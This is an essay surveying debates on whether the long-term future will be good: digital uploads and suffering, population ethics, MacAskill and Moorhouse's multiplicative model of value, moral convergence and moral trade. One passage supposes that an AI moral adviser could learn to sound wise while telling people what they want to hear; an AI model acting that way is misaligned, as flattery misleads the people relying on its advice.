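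In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy of uploads, which he calls ems. Competition drives their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, and most are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They work most of the time, but Hanson expects many of them to like their lives, because people who love their work tend to do it well, and employers will copy the best workers. An employer could save a copy of someone who has just come back from a holiday, then run a thousand fresh copies whenever a difficult job came up.

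This works only as long as enjoyment makes workers more productive. Some very productive people are driven by anxiety, and an employer who tested both anxious ems and happy ones would copy whichever did more work. Competition would also favour ems who say they are content, since complaints waste time and put off customers, so their reports would be poor evidence of how they felt. Hanson's ems at least start out with human minds, but competition might later remove their feelings, or their consciousness altogether, as Nick Bostrom feared.

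Tomasik worries that a large AI system might contain many simpler processes that learn from something like punishment, and that if any of these can suffer, nobody would notice. He calls them "suffering subroutines". It is hard to know how seriously to take the idea because we don't know whether very simple processes can feel anything, and the same uncertainty applies to ants. But there could be so many of these processes that even a small chance of suffering would matter.

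Suffering could also be useful for reasons other than motivating workers. A scientist might simulate a disease in a conscious mind because an unconscious one would give the wrong answer. A player might want the characters in a historical game to have real feelings. Someone might threaten to torture copies of a rival's friends, though a threat that works need not be carried out. West later said he had become more worried about suffering being useful, but he pointed out that a few such uses would not make the whole future bad, because that would require most computing to involve suffering.

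### Is the future good on balance?

In 2022 Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, surveyed the arguments about whether human expansion into space would do more good than harm. The arguments for good included past progress, people's tendency to want good more than bad, and the benefits of cooperation. The arguments for harm included humanity's treatment of animals, the uses of threats, and the many ways a life can go wrong. He scored each argument and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

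Anthis's scores are his own impressions, and he warned readers not to take them too seriously. The arguments also overlap, so a reader could easily count the same evidence several times. Factory farming, for example, could be an unintended side effect, which would support the view that people mean well, or something people knowingly choose to continue, which would support the opposite view. But the survey is useful because it shows how many separate judgements go into a confident claim that the future will be good.

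Anthis also rejects a common attempt to avoid the question by saying that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide what to do. That plan is good only if the descendants will choose well, and the two sides disagree partly about whether they will.

People can disagree about the sign of the future because they expect different things to happen, or because they give suffering a different weight. Let *H* be the amount of happiness in the future, *D* the amount of suffering, and *w* the weight of a unit of suffering compared with a unit of happiness. The future's value is then

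*H* − *wD*.

Suppose Ann expects 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and weighs them equally. Her total is 95. Ben expects the same future but thinks a unit of suffering matters 30 times as much as a unit of happiness, so his total is 100 − 150 = −50. Cara weighs them equally but expects 150 units of suffering along with the 100 of happiness, so her total is also −50. Good evidence that digital workers will be happy should change Cara's mind. It should have much less effect on Ben, who already expects little suffering.

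West and Buhler disagree mostly about *H* and *D*. Mogensen asks whether *w* could be so large that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. He shows that this conclusion follows from two claims many people accept. The first is that ten billion people in lifelong agony would be worse than any number of people whose lives are only just not worth living. The second is that adding happy lives always makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with them.

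Take any number of happy lives. By the second claim, some huge number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. By the first, ten billion lives in agony are worse than all those slightly bad lives, so ten billion lives in agony outweigh the happy lives too. One such life must then be enough. If a single life in agony were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives, ten billion of them would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first claim. (The proof also assumes that any two populations can be ranked consistently, and that people whom a change doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking.)

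Few people want to accept this, because it seems to imply that a universe with no sentient life would be better than almost any future. Giving up the assumption that all populations can be ranked doesn't help much, since ten billion lives in agony would still outweigh any number of happy ones. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, so if more than one in a billion billion of them lived in agony, there would be more than ten billion such lives.

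Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Some people support it with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Mogensen thinks readers object mainly to the citizens using the child. When he imagines instead a child in a distant country whose suffering doesn't cause the city's happiness, he no longer has the intuition that this happiness can't justify letting the child suffer.

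One way to escape the conclusion is to reject the first claim and accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives in agony. Anyone who simply adds up happiness and suffering already believes this. Mogensen also considers rejecting the second claim, which would mean that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. This would greatly change how we judge the world today. If the lives of young fish and meat chickens are only slightly bad, the best human lives could outweigh them, however many there are. But rejecting the second claim gives no reason to think that the best human lives could outweigh the life of an animal or a digital worker in real agony.

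## Is a rich and peaceful future already close to the best one?

A future with almost no suffering could still be much less good than it could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

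Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that a rich and peaceful future would be far better than the world today, but they argue that it would probably have only a small part of the value people could achieve.

They measure value with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they admit that their own intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over that gamble. They think these intuitions are mistaken. (Even if the gamble is better, it might be wrong to take it, since it risks other people's lives.)

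### What could be wrong with a common-sense utopia?

People in a rich and peaceful future might be making a moral mistake that none of them has noticed. Most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, often without seeing anything wrong. Many people also think that today's world contains a moral catastrophe, though they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million deaths a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. Others point to children dying of preventable diseases, the extinction of species or the spread of atheism.

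These people can't all be right, so their complaints don't prove that today's world is a catastrophe. But the complaints do give anyone unsure which moral view is correct a good reason not to assume that a society is fine just because its members are happy with it.

A safe choice can be hard to find, for example when choosing a population size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the small population is worth 10 trillion and the large one 50 trillion, so choosing the small one loses four-fifths of the available value.

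On a critical-level view, a life adds value if its wellbeing is above some threshold and subtracts value if it is below. With a threshold of 10, the small population is worth 100 billion × (100 − 10) = 9 trillion, while the large one is worth 10 trillion × (5 − 10) = −50 trillion, even though people in either society might be quite content.

Digital minds raise similar problems. A common-sense utopia by definition contains little digital suffering, but people might still own digital minds and give them much worse lives than they could have had. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. If switching one off kills it, and death is bad in itself, a happy society might be killing them in enormous numbers. Giving them full rights could also be a mistake, because they might multiply quickly and outvote everyone else. That would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

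Nearly all the resources people could ever use are in space. If anyone may claim a star by reaching it first, a few people may end up with almost everything. If everyone gets an equal share and trade is limited, many shares will go to people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists, and some people who give great weight to suffering, might think it catastrophic to settle other stars at all. On the total view, leaving those stars empty would waste nearly all the available value.

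Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes. A society might fill the world with identical lives when variety matters, or ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban many drugs. It might also be too impatient. To adapt one of their examples, someone who discounts the future by 2% a year would accept losing half a unit of value in every year from 2400 onwards to gain one unit next year. Over a million years, that adds up to a loss of about half a million units.

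They also suspect that a near-best future looks closer than it is. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, but once they have it, they get used to it and want something else. We may be making the same mistake about whole civilisations. I don't put much weight on this argument, because getting used to a good thing doesn't make it less good.

### Multiplying the factors

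One mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the things that make a future good multiply one another. Suppose the value of the future is the product of ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. If every factor scores 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the product is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

One very low score lowers the product even more. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

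In a simple version of the model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the factors are independent. The expected value of a future with *N* factors is then (1/2)^*N*. With five factors it is about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others reaches only 0.034. A future at the 99.99th percentile reaches about 0.64, and about one in 160 futures reaches at least half that value.

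This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If the ten factors contributed separately and we averaged them, a society that scored 0.8 on each would achieve 0.8 of the possible value. A society that scored 1 on nine factors and 0 on the tenth would achieve 0.9, rather than the 0 it gets when we multiply.

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by comparing it with personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied. They also suggest that someone with money, friends and good physical health but severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best. That is plausible, but the friends still have some value. Some flaws may remove only a small part of a future's value. If each of ten flaws could remove at most a tenth, so that each factor fell between 0.9 and 1, the expected product would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The model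 therefore gives a pessimistic result only if many of the factors can each destroy most of the value. On the total view, a small population clearly can, but it is much less obvious that a lack of variety can.

When the scores are uncertain, the expected value of the future depends on whether the factors are independent. Suppose each of the ten factors has an 80% chance of scoring 1 and a 20% chance of scoring 0. If they are independent, the chance that all ten score 1 is about 11%, so the expected value is 0.11. If they always score the same, the expected value is 0.8, even though each factor's chance of scoring 1 is still 80%. Moorhouse made this point in the comments on the forum summary. The factors seem likely to be somewhat connected, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population too.

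Carl Shulman objected in the same comments that if the future is this fragile, fixing one thing will still leave it a failure. For example, if its value is the product of a hundred factors, each at 0.8, the future achieves about 2 parts in 10 billion of the possible value, and making one factor perfect raises this to only 2.5 parts. Shulman thought there was much more to gain in worlds where many things tend to go right together. MacAskill replied that the benefit of fixing one thing depends on the number of factors. With five factors at 0.8, making one perfect raises the value from 0.33 to 0.41, a worthwhile gain.

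### Which moral views make the target narrow?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask how common mostly-great futures are on different moral views. A mostly-great future has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They call a view "fussy" if such futures would be very rare, say less than 1% of the total, unless people tried harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about. They call a view "easygoing" if such futures would be common.

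Linear views, such as total utilitarianism, hold that value rises in proportion to the resources people use well. These views are fussy, meaning that few possible futures come close to the best one by their standards. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

A society would also have to use those galaxies in the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best use of resources probably produces far more value than almost any other. That use might be a civilisation that fills a planet for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built,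 but scale alone would make a linear view fussy.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which many people find absurd. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that adding more good things eventually makes little difference.

If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Value may level off over the whole curve, but the short stretch that humanity can affect is almost straight. For human purposes the view is therefore linear again, which makes it fussy.

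An easygoing view has to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, and the limit has to be low enough for humanity to get near it. The result then depends on whether we count good and bad things together or apart. Suppose one common-sense utopia contains one unit of good, and *x* units of good are worth

*x* / (*x* + 1).

One unit is then worth 0.5, and no amount is worth more than 1. Suppose also that *x* units of bad are as bad as *x* units of good are good. We can count them together, by subtracting the bad units from the good ones and applying the formula to what is left, or separately, by applying the formula to each and then subtracting the results.

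The table compares these two methods with a linear view. It shows each future's value as a share of the best feasible future's value. For simplicity, the best feasible future is assumed to be a common-sense utopia around each of the 10²² stars within reach.

| Units of good and bad | Linear | Limited, counting together | Limited, counting apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 0 bad | 10⁻²² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
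| 5 good, 0 bad | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 good, 1 bad | 9 × 10⁻²² | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,001 good, 1,000,000 bad | 10⁻²² | 0.50 | Almost 0 |
| About 10²² good, 1 bad | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Just under 0.50 |

If good and bad are counted separately, a future can easily reach the limit on good things, but a single unit of bad then removes half the future's value. In the bottom row, only one part in 10²² is bad. The same share of the world's wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that this view is fussy too, because it requires a future with essentially nothing bad in it. The view is even fussier if there is no limit on how bad things can get. They think there probably shouldn't be such a limit, since a civilisation close to it could add any amount of suffering without making things much worse morally.

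Counting good and bad together gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. In the fourth row of the table, a million units of good cancel a million units of bad, and adding one common-sense utopia raises the value of the whole from zero to half the maximum. It seems strange that such a small change could matter so much. Any view that values only the difference humanity makes can also imply that one option is better than another, even when the second gives the universe as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of value. And if good has a limit but bad does not, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so early extinction may look attractive.

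A commenter called OscarD proposed avoiding the sudden jump by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. Adding one happy galaxy to countless others would then barely change the result. MacAskill agreed that this works and credited Yew-Kwang Ng with the simplest view of this kind, but thought it had other problems. It is still linear in practice unless it leaves out the rest of the universe, it makes the value of one place depend on what happens elsewhere, and it probably favours early extinction.

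The case against easygoing views therefore depends on how we weigh their defects against those of linear views, not on the sudden jump. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject easygoing views largely because these views have strange implications, but preferring a tiny chance of a near-best future to a guaranteed common-sense utopia is also strange. Their argument makes it hard to be confident that a good world is nearly as good as the best, but is less successful at showing that this is unlikely.

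### What if we don't know which view is right?

Someone who is unsure might try taking an average. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who divides her confidence equally between three utilitarian views. On one, value has no limit and a common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the others, good has a limit and a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. The average is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53,

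which would make a common-sense utopia mostly great after all.

This method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this assumption with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that sets no limit on value, the best feasible future therefore turned out to be over a billion times better. Anyone who still scored that future as 1 would have had to give the view less than a billionth of its previous weight when comparing outcomes of a fixed size. It would be absurd to give a view so much less weight because more is at stake than people thought.

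One alternative is to scale the views so that value varies equally across possible futures on each view. Another is to use something two views agree on, such as how bad suffering is, as a common measure. Both methods give views that set no limit on value more influence over choices between good futures, so they favour fussiness.

The choice of method can reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious plan offers a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If we fix extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, because on one of the three views the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Equalising the variation makes the cautious plan slightly better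 than the ambitious one, while using points of agreement as a common measure makes the ambitious plan much better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw only tentative conclusions from this, and they mention a counterargument. If value has no limit, the most important possibilities may be universes where people could create far more value than in ours. A moral view that puts no limit on value might then deserve most of its influence in those universes and very little here.

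### Is a good world good enough?

The product model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, because every factor lies between 0 and 1. It could do so if one factor, such as the quality of lives, were allowed to fall below zero. An increase in population would then make the future worse when that quality was negative. Allowing more than one factor to fall below zero would cause errors, because two negative factors would multiply to make a positive one.

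In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures were unimportant or very unlikely. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, but he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Including negative futures would not make a near-best future easier to reach, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to help civilisation expand.

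Another objection is that comparing every future with the best feasible one makes a wonderful world sound worthless. Moorhouse raised this problem himself. A future with one 100,000th of the best possible value sounds barren, but he stressed that all the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real, and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far. This reply is right, and it shows that phrases such as "losing almost all value" can mislead, because the people in a common-sense utopia need not have lost anything they ever had. Linear and easygoing views disagree about whether it is a catastrophe that they didn't fill other galaxies with happy people.

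Moorhouse also said that several hopeful positions were "not totally doomed". Some rely on future people discovering and adopting good values. Others rely on people having modest wishes. Someone might care about things that other people can easily provide, or she might want only her own part of the universe to go well and the rest to be free of anything morally repugnant. This modest position is probably close to what many people believe, but it still requires everyone else to avoid whatever she finds repugnant, which could include owning digital minds.

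One reader accepted that the target was narrow but doubted that people should aim at it. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's analogy of a voyage to an island, he wanted to improve the ship so that it moved reliably into better waters, even if it never reached the island. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake, because we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. But people might also settle permanently for a very good future that was easy to reach. They would lose little on an easygoing view, but on a linear view they could lose almost everything they might have achieved.

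## Would reflection and bargaining bring people to the good?

Forethought argues that a near-best future could be likely even if very few possible futures are that good, because people might aim for it. Similarly, very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. People with power might work out what is best and want to bring it about. If most of them don't, the few who do might still get what they need by bargaining with everyone else.

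Many people are confident that reflection and bargaining would bring most people to the good. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say they were surprised by how many people thought that even a single world ruler would have quite a good chance of creating a near-best future.

### Why thoughtful people might come to agree

Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, an online essay, goes much further and predicts that new facts can eventually settle almost all moral disagreements. For example, it argues that there is probably a true answer to how much a chicken's experiences matter compared with a person's, and that research could find it.

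The essay applies the same idea to people who give suffering more weight than happiness. They may have noticed that the worst human suffering is far more intense than the best human happiness, and mistaken this for a moral difference between the two. If scientists could compare experiences directly, these people might find that they no longer disagreed with those who give equal amounts of suffering and happiness equal weight.

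People also make reasoning errors that they would admit if someone pointed them out. They often prefer helping one named person to helping a large, anonymous group. But most would agree that it is better to help that person and several others than to help her alone, even if they never learn her name.

A superintelligent adviser, an AI far more capable than any human, could help find both kinds of error. Nick Bostrom has compared our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because human brains may be barely able to do philosophy at all. Forethought expects that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years, using different starting points and methods.

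Some philosophers expect ideal thinkers to agree. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational, and he had some confidence that fully rational people would want the same things. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree. He also thought that people would hold similar views about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the same arguments and were free from distorting influences. In an earlier book, he pointed out that secular ethics is a very young subject, so its present disputes are weak evidence that agreement is impossible.

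Smith's view is less reassuring than it sounds. He thought that claims about reasons can be true only if rational people's desires would converge, so someone who doubts that they would can accept his view and conclude that there are no such reasons. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, a working draft on the same problem, notes that David Sobel holds a related view of value but denies that convergence is likely, while David Lewis left the matter open. Parfit's critics, including Susan Wolf, doubted that the three theories were converging at all.

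*Notes on the possibility of moral progress* offers some evidence that philosophy advances. Of the 41 philosophical thought experiments on a Wikipedia list, 28 date from after 1900. But only three are from 1990 or later, so the list hardly shows that progress is speeding up. Recent examples may not have had time to become famous, though.

The same essay admits that facts may never settle whether anything besides experience can be good or bad, or whether equal experiences matter equally whoever has them. One commenter thought he would be worse off if he were fooled into believing his wishes had come true than if they really had, even though he would feel just as happy. Measuring his happiness wouldn't show whether he was right. Even if facts resolved nine moral disputes out of ten, a dispute like this one could lead people to want very different futures.

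### Walkers who have not gone far

People with different moral views agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought thinks this agreement is a poor guide to what they will want later, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied desires can both support curing malaria. With advanced technology, the person who values pleasure might want to create minds in unchanging bliss with hardly any desires, and the person who values satisfied desires might regard those minds' lives as almost worthless.

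Forethought compares people reflecting on morality to walkers who set out from the same spot. After two of them have each walked ten metres, they can't be more than twenty metres apart. After a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will have separated them widely. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason their views are close together.

In a footnote, Forethought models reflection as a random walk in two dimensions. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The commenter OscarD objected that the choice of two dimensions was arbitrary. Moorhouse agreed, but said that views would drift apart even faster with more dimensions.

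A more important assumption is that nothing pulls the views together. Suppose each view moves one step left or right at random every year. After 10,000 years, two views that started together will typically be about 140 steps apart. Now suppose each view also moves 1% of the way towards the same point every year. The typical gap then levels off at about ten steps, however many years pass.

The image is therefore a good reason not to infer much from present agreement, but it doesn't show that people would diverge. A weak pull could keep them fairly close. Whether that is close enough depends on how near the truth their views must be. If only views within one step of the truth lead to a near-best future, a gap of ten steps is still too wide.

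### If there is a moral truth

Moral truth is an obvious candidate for such a pull. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but adds that the truth might seem so strange that people would not want to act on it. The working draft observes that our concerns reflect the fact that intelligence developed in primates rather than in bees, lobsters or tigers. It would therefore be lucky if the moral facts matched those concerns.

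How serious this is depends partly on what it means to hold a moral belief. Internalists say that anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. If they are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make demands on them, as many of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists say that someone can believe stealing is wrong and not care. In that case, everyone might discover the truth and carry on as before, just as people who agree that they ought to give more to charity often don't.

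The draft suggests that moral truth might attract rational people as strongly as mathematical truth does. But mathematicians rarely have to give anything up when they accept a proof. People who accepted a moral truth might have to give up most of their wealth, so many would have a motive to look for a flaw in the argument for it.

Another answer is that people can come to accept strange ideas gradually. Forethought gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. He would probably have been baffled, yet many people now take the idea for granted because they grew up with the things that make it understandable. OscarD suggested that moral truth could also spread this way. Most people follow the customs around them, but a few look for what is really right, and they might slowly change humanity's direction over many generations. This resembles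 Huemer's account of reformers, though OscarD was less sure that anyone has access to moral truth.

Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are, on average, more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD answered that people who seek the truth should still push views toward it, even if being true doesn't help an idea spread, as long as it doesn't hinder it. This could fail if the truth were so complicated that simpler errors always spread more easily.

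OscarD's answer makes Forethought's argument much weaker if humanity has a very long time to reflect. It weakens the argument less if people make the most important decisions soon, because a slight pull toward the good takes many generations to have a large effect.

### If there isn't

Antirealists avoid the problem of an alien truth, because in their view what is best depends on people's attitudes. In the simplest version, a future is better from Ann's point of view if she prefers it. Ann and Ben already want different things, so this version gives no reason to expect them to agree about which future is better. Many antirealists instead appeal to what Ann would want after ideal reflection, when she and Ben might end up with the same view.

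Forethought thinks Ann and Ben probably wouldn't reach the same view, even if they started with similar intuitions. Suppose both become classical utilitarians and want as much pleasure as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences produce the most of it per unit of resources. Parfit pointed out that satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If no objective fact makes one experience the most valuable, then to agree, Ann and Ben would have to choose the same one from a vast range, including many that no human has ever had.

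Their methods of reflection may also differ. Ann might give up a strong intuition to make her views consistent, while Ben might tolerate the inconsistency. Ben might also refuse to follow any argument that would make him too different from who he is now. Antirealists can't easily reply that one of these methods is objectively correct, since doubts about objective correctness usually led them to antirealism.

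*Science-informed normativity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how a shared discovery can leave people's values undecided. An egoist and a utilitarian both accept Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist can no longer care about her "future self" as one definite thing. She might decide that her later self is not so different from other people and begin to care about them too, or she might care about later people only as far as they resemble her now, and both choices fit what she has learned.

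The post treats realism and antirealism as two ends of a spectrum that runs from converging to diverging values. This usefully corrects the dilemma, because people could agree about a great deal without agreeing about everything.

One reply to Forethought is that minds are naturally drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, so everyone could agree to produce whatever attracts minds most. Forethought answers that people often value experiences they don't find attractive, such as leaving their comfort zone, and that some love the hard exercise or sad films that others avoid.

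Some of its early readers replied instead that, after reflection, they expected to want other people to get what those people want, so a world of varied values might suit them well. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever, because reflection may change both people beyond recognition. That is a fair warning to someone who hopes others will end up sharing their preferences, but it is less convincing against someone who wants others to get whatever they turn out to want.

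An antirealist with modest wishes, of the kind Moorhouse described, doesn't need convergence. Forethought accepts this, but says that anyone reading its essay probably doesn't hold such a view. That may be true, but that's no reason to think modest wishes are rare.

### Would people listen to wiser advisers?

Better advice will change the future only if people ask for it and act on it. Politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. People might use AI advisers in the same way. A religious believer could ask for help within his faith, and a selfish person could ask how to get more of what she wants.

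Even people who trust an adviser's reasoning may not want to follow it. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that, after countless years of reflection, you would no longer see why your partner should matter more than a stranger. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Forethought thinks most people today would dismiss such open-ended reflection as confusing, expect it to change nothing, or find the person it produced undesirably alien.

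Building a good adviser may also be hard. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says he sees no strong reason why AI systems couldn't reason about morality as genuinely as people do. But developers can train a skill much more easily when they have plenty of uncontroversially correct answers, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An adviser might therefore learn to sound wise while telling people what they want to hear.

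*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the whole series, questions whether reflection is the right method for finding moral truth. If people instead recognise moral truths through a moral sense, an AI without one could be a bad guide however well it reasoned. The reply gives no evidence for such a sense, but Forethought's argument does assume that reflection is the right method.

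Good advisers could at least reveal which moral disagreements are fundamental. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among rational people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts and were willing to change their minds. Nobody has ever met those conditions, but people with excellent advisers might come much closer. The test would work only if the advisers were independent. If one company trained them all, its customers might come to agree because they had in effect listened to the same adviser.

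Forethought concludes that most powerful people are unlikely to converge on the right view and act on it. Its arguments show that we shouldn't rely on such convergence, but not that hardly anyone would reach the right view and act on it.

### What a minority could buy

A rich collector might want every Roman coin that bears a portrait of Julius Caesar. Even with only a tiny part of the world's wealth, he could buy most of them, because their owners would rather have his money. People who care about morality can make similar bargains. Annie hates waste and Bob hates litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Toby Ord called such exchanges moral trade.

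Forethought imagines two groups dividing the universe. The majority wants a common-sense utopia and needs only one galaxy for it, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want.

To see how a small group could do this, suppose that one person in a thousand is a total utilitarian, and that everyone starts with an equal claim to the Milky Way and to 20 billion distant galaxies. The utilitarians then own a thousandth of the Milky Way and 20 million of the distant galaxies. They can offer their share of the Milky Way in return for the rest of the distant galaxies, which the majority owns but has no use for. If the majority accepts, the utilitarians will own all 20 billion, about a thousand times as many galaxies as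 they started with.

Groups can also trade because they differ over timing or risk. Some may want benefits soon while others are happy to wait, or one may accept a risk that another wants to avoid, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A minority that cares about digital minds might pay the minds' owners to treat them well, and could achieve a lot if good treatment was cheap. Forethought also expects AI to make bargaining easier by finding deals that people would miss and writing contracts that nobody can break. The groups would probably bargain before anyone had settled most of space, so they would be trading claims to galaxies that nobody had reached.

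*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only if some people but not most hold the right view and those people have significant power. It considers this combination very specific and perhaps unlikely. The first condition is fairly loose, since Forethought counts any minority larger than about one person in a million, or around 8,000 people today. The second condition is a more serious problem, because people with nothing to offer can't trade.

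### When two groups want the same galaxies

The bargain over the Milky Way works because only one side wants more and more space. If both sides value each additional galaxy as much as the last, one side can gain a galaxy only if the other loses one. People who aren't altruists might also value galaxies this way, for example because they want to collect them or build ever more shrines to themselves.

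Two such groups can still gain from a compromise if one use of resources serves both. Suppose one group values only bliss, the other values only wisdom, and each owns half of all resources. If they act separately, each gets 50% of what it could achieve with all the resources. If they pool their resources to create people who are both blissful and wise, and this achieves 90% of what each group could get from the same resources, both rise from 50% to 90%. But if combining bliss and wisdom achieves only 40% of each, both groups do better apart.

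Forethought suspects that compromises of this kind will usually fail, because the most efficient way to produce one thing is unlikely to be a good way to produce another. People with similar views may even find it harder to compromise than people with very different ones. For example, two people who each want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, can't build temples that satisfy them both, but either might do much better by trading with an environmentalist.

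If more resources are always better according to the right moral view, how much its supporters achieve will depend largely on how much they own before they start to trade. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in *N* is altruistic at the time of the bargaining, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources.

Forethought doesn't derive this number, but it is what we would get if all altruists had such wants and only a tenth of the whole population did:

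(1/*N*) / (1/10) = 10/*N*.

If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up 1% of those competing for distant galaxies, because most people wouldn't want those galaxies. If great wealth or long reflection made everyone want them, the altruists' share would fall to 0.1%. The share who support the right moral view would be smaller still, because not all altruists would hold it.

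### Threats, rulers and majorities

Trade improves the world by each side's standards, but a threat can make it worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, Bob will probably wish she had never existed, whether or not he pays. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

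Threats that people carry out could cause enormous harm with few resources. Suppose 1% of all resources go into producing the worst things possible and the other 99% into producing the best. If good and bad weigh equally, the future achieves 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of its potential. If bad weighs 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

The table shows how Forethought judges the prospects of reaching a mostly-great future through trade.

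| What the right view says about value | If people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, with good and bad counted together | Likely, unless bad weighs much more than good | Likely |
| Limited, with good and bad counted apart | Unlikely | Likely |
| Grows in proportion to resources | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The middle row seems to overstate the prospects for a world without threats. When good and bad count separately, even one bad star system can spoil the future, as MacAskill and Moorhouse showed. Someone could easily create that much suffering out of cruelty or carelessness. Stopping threats would remove one source of harm, but on this view the future would go well only if nearly all the others disappeared too.

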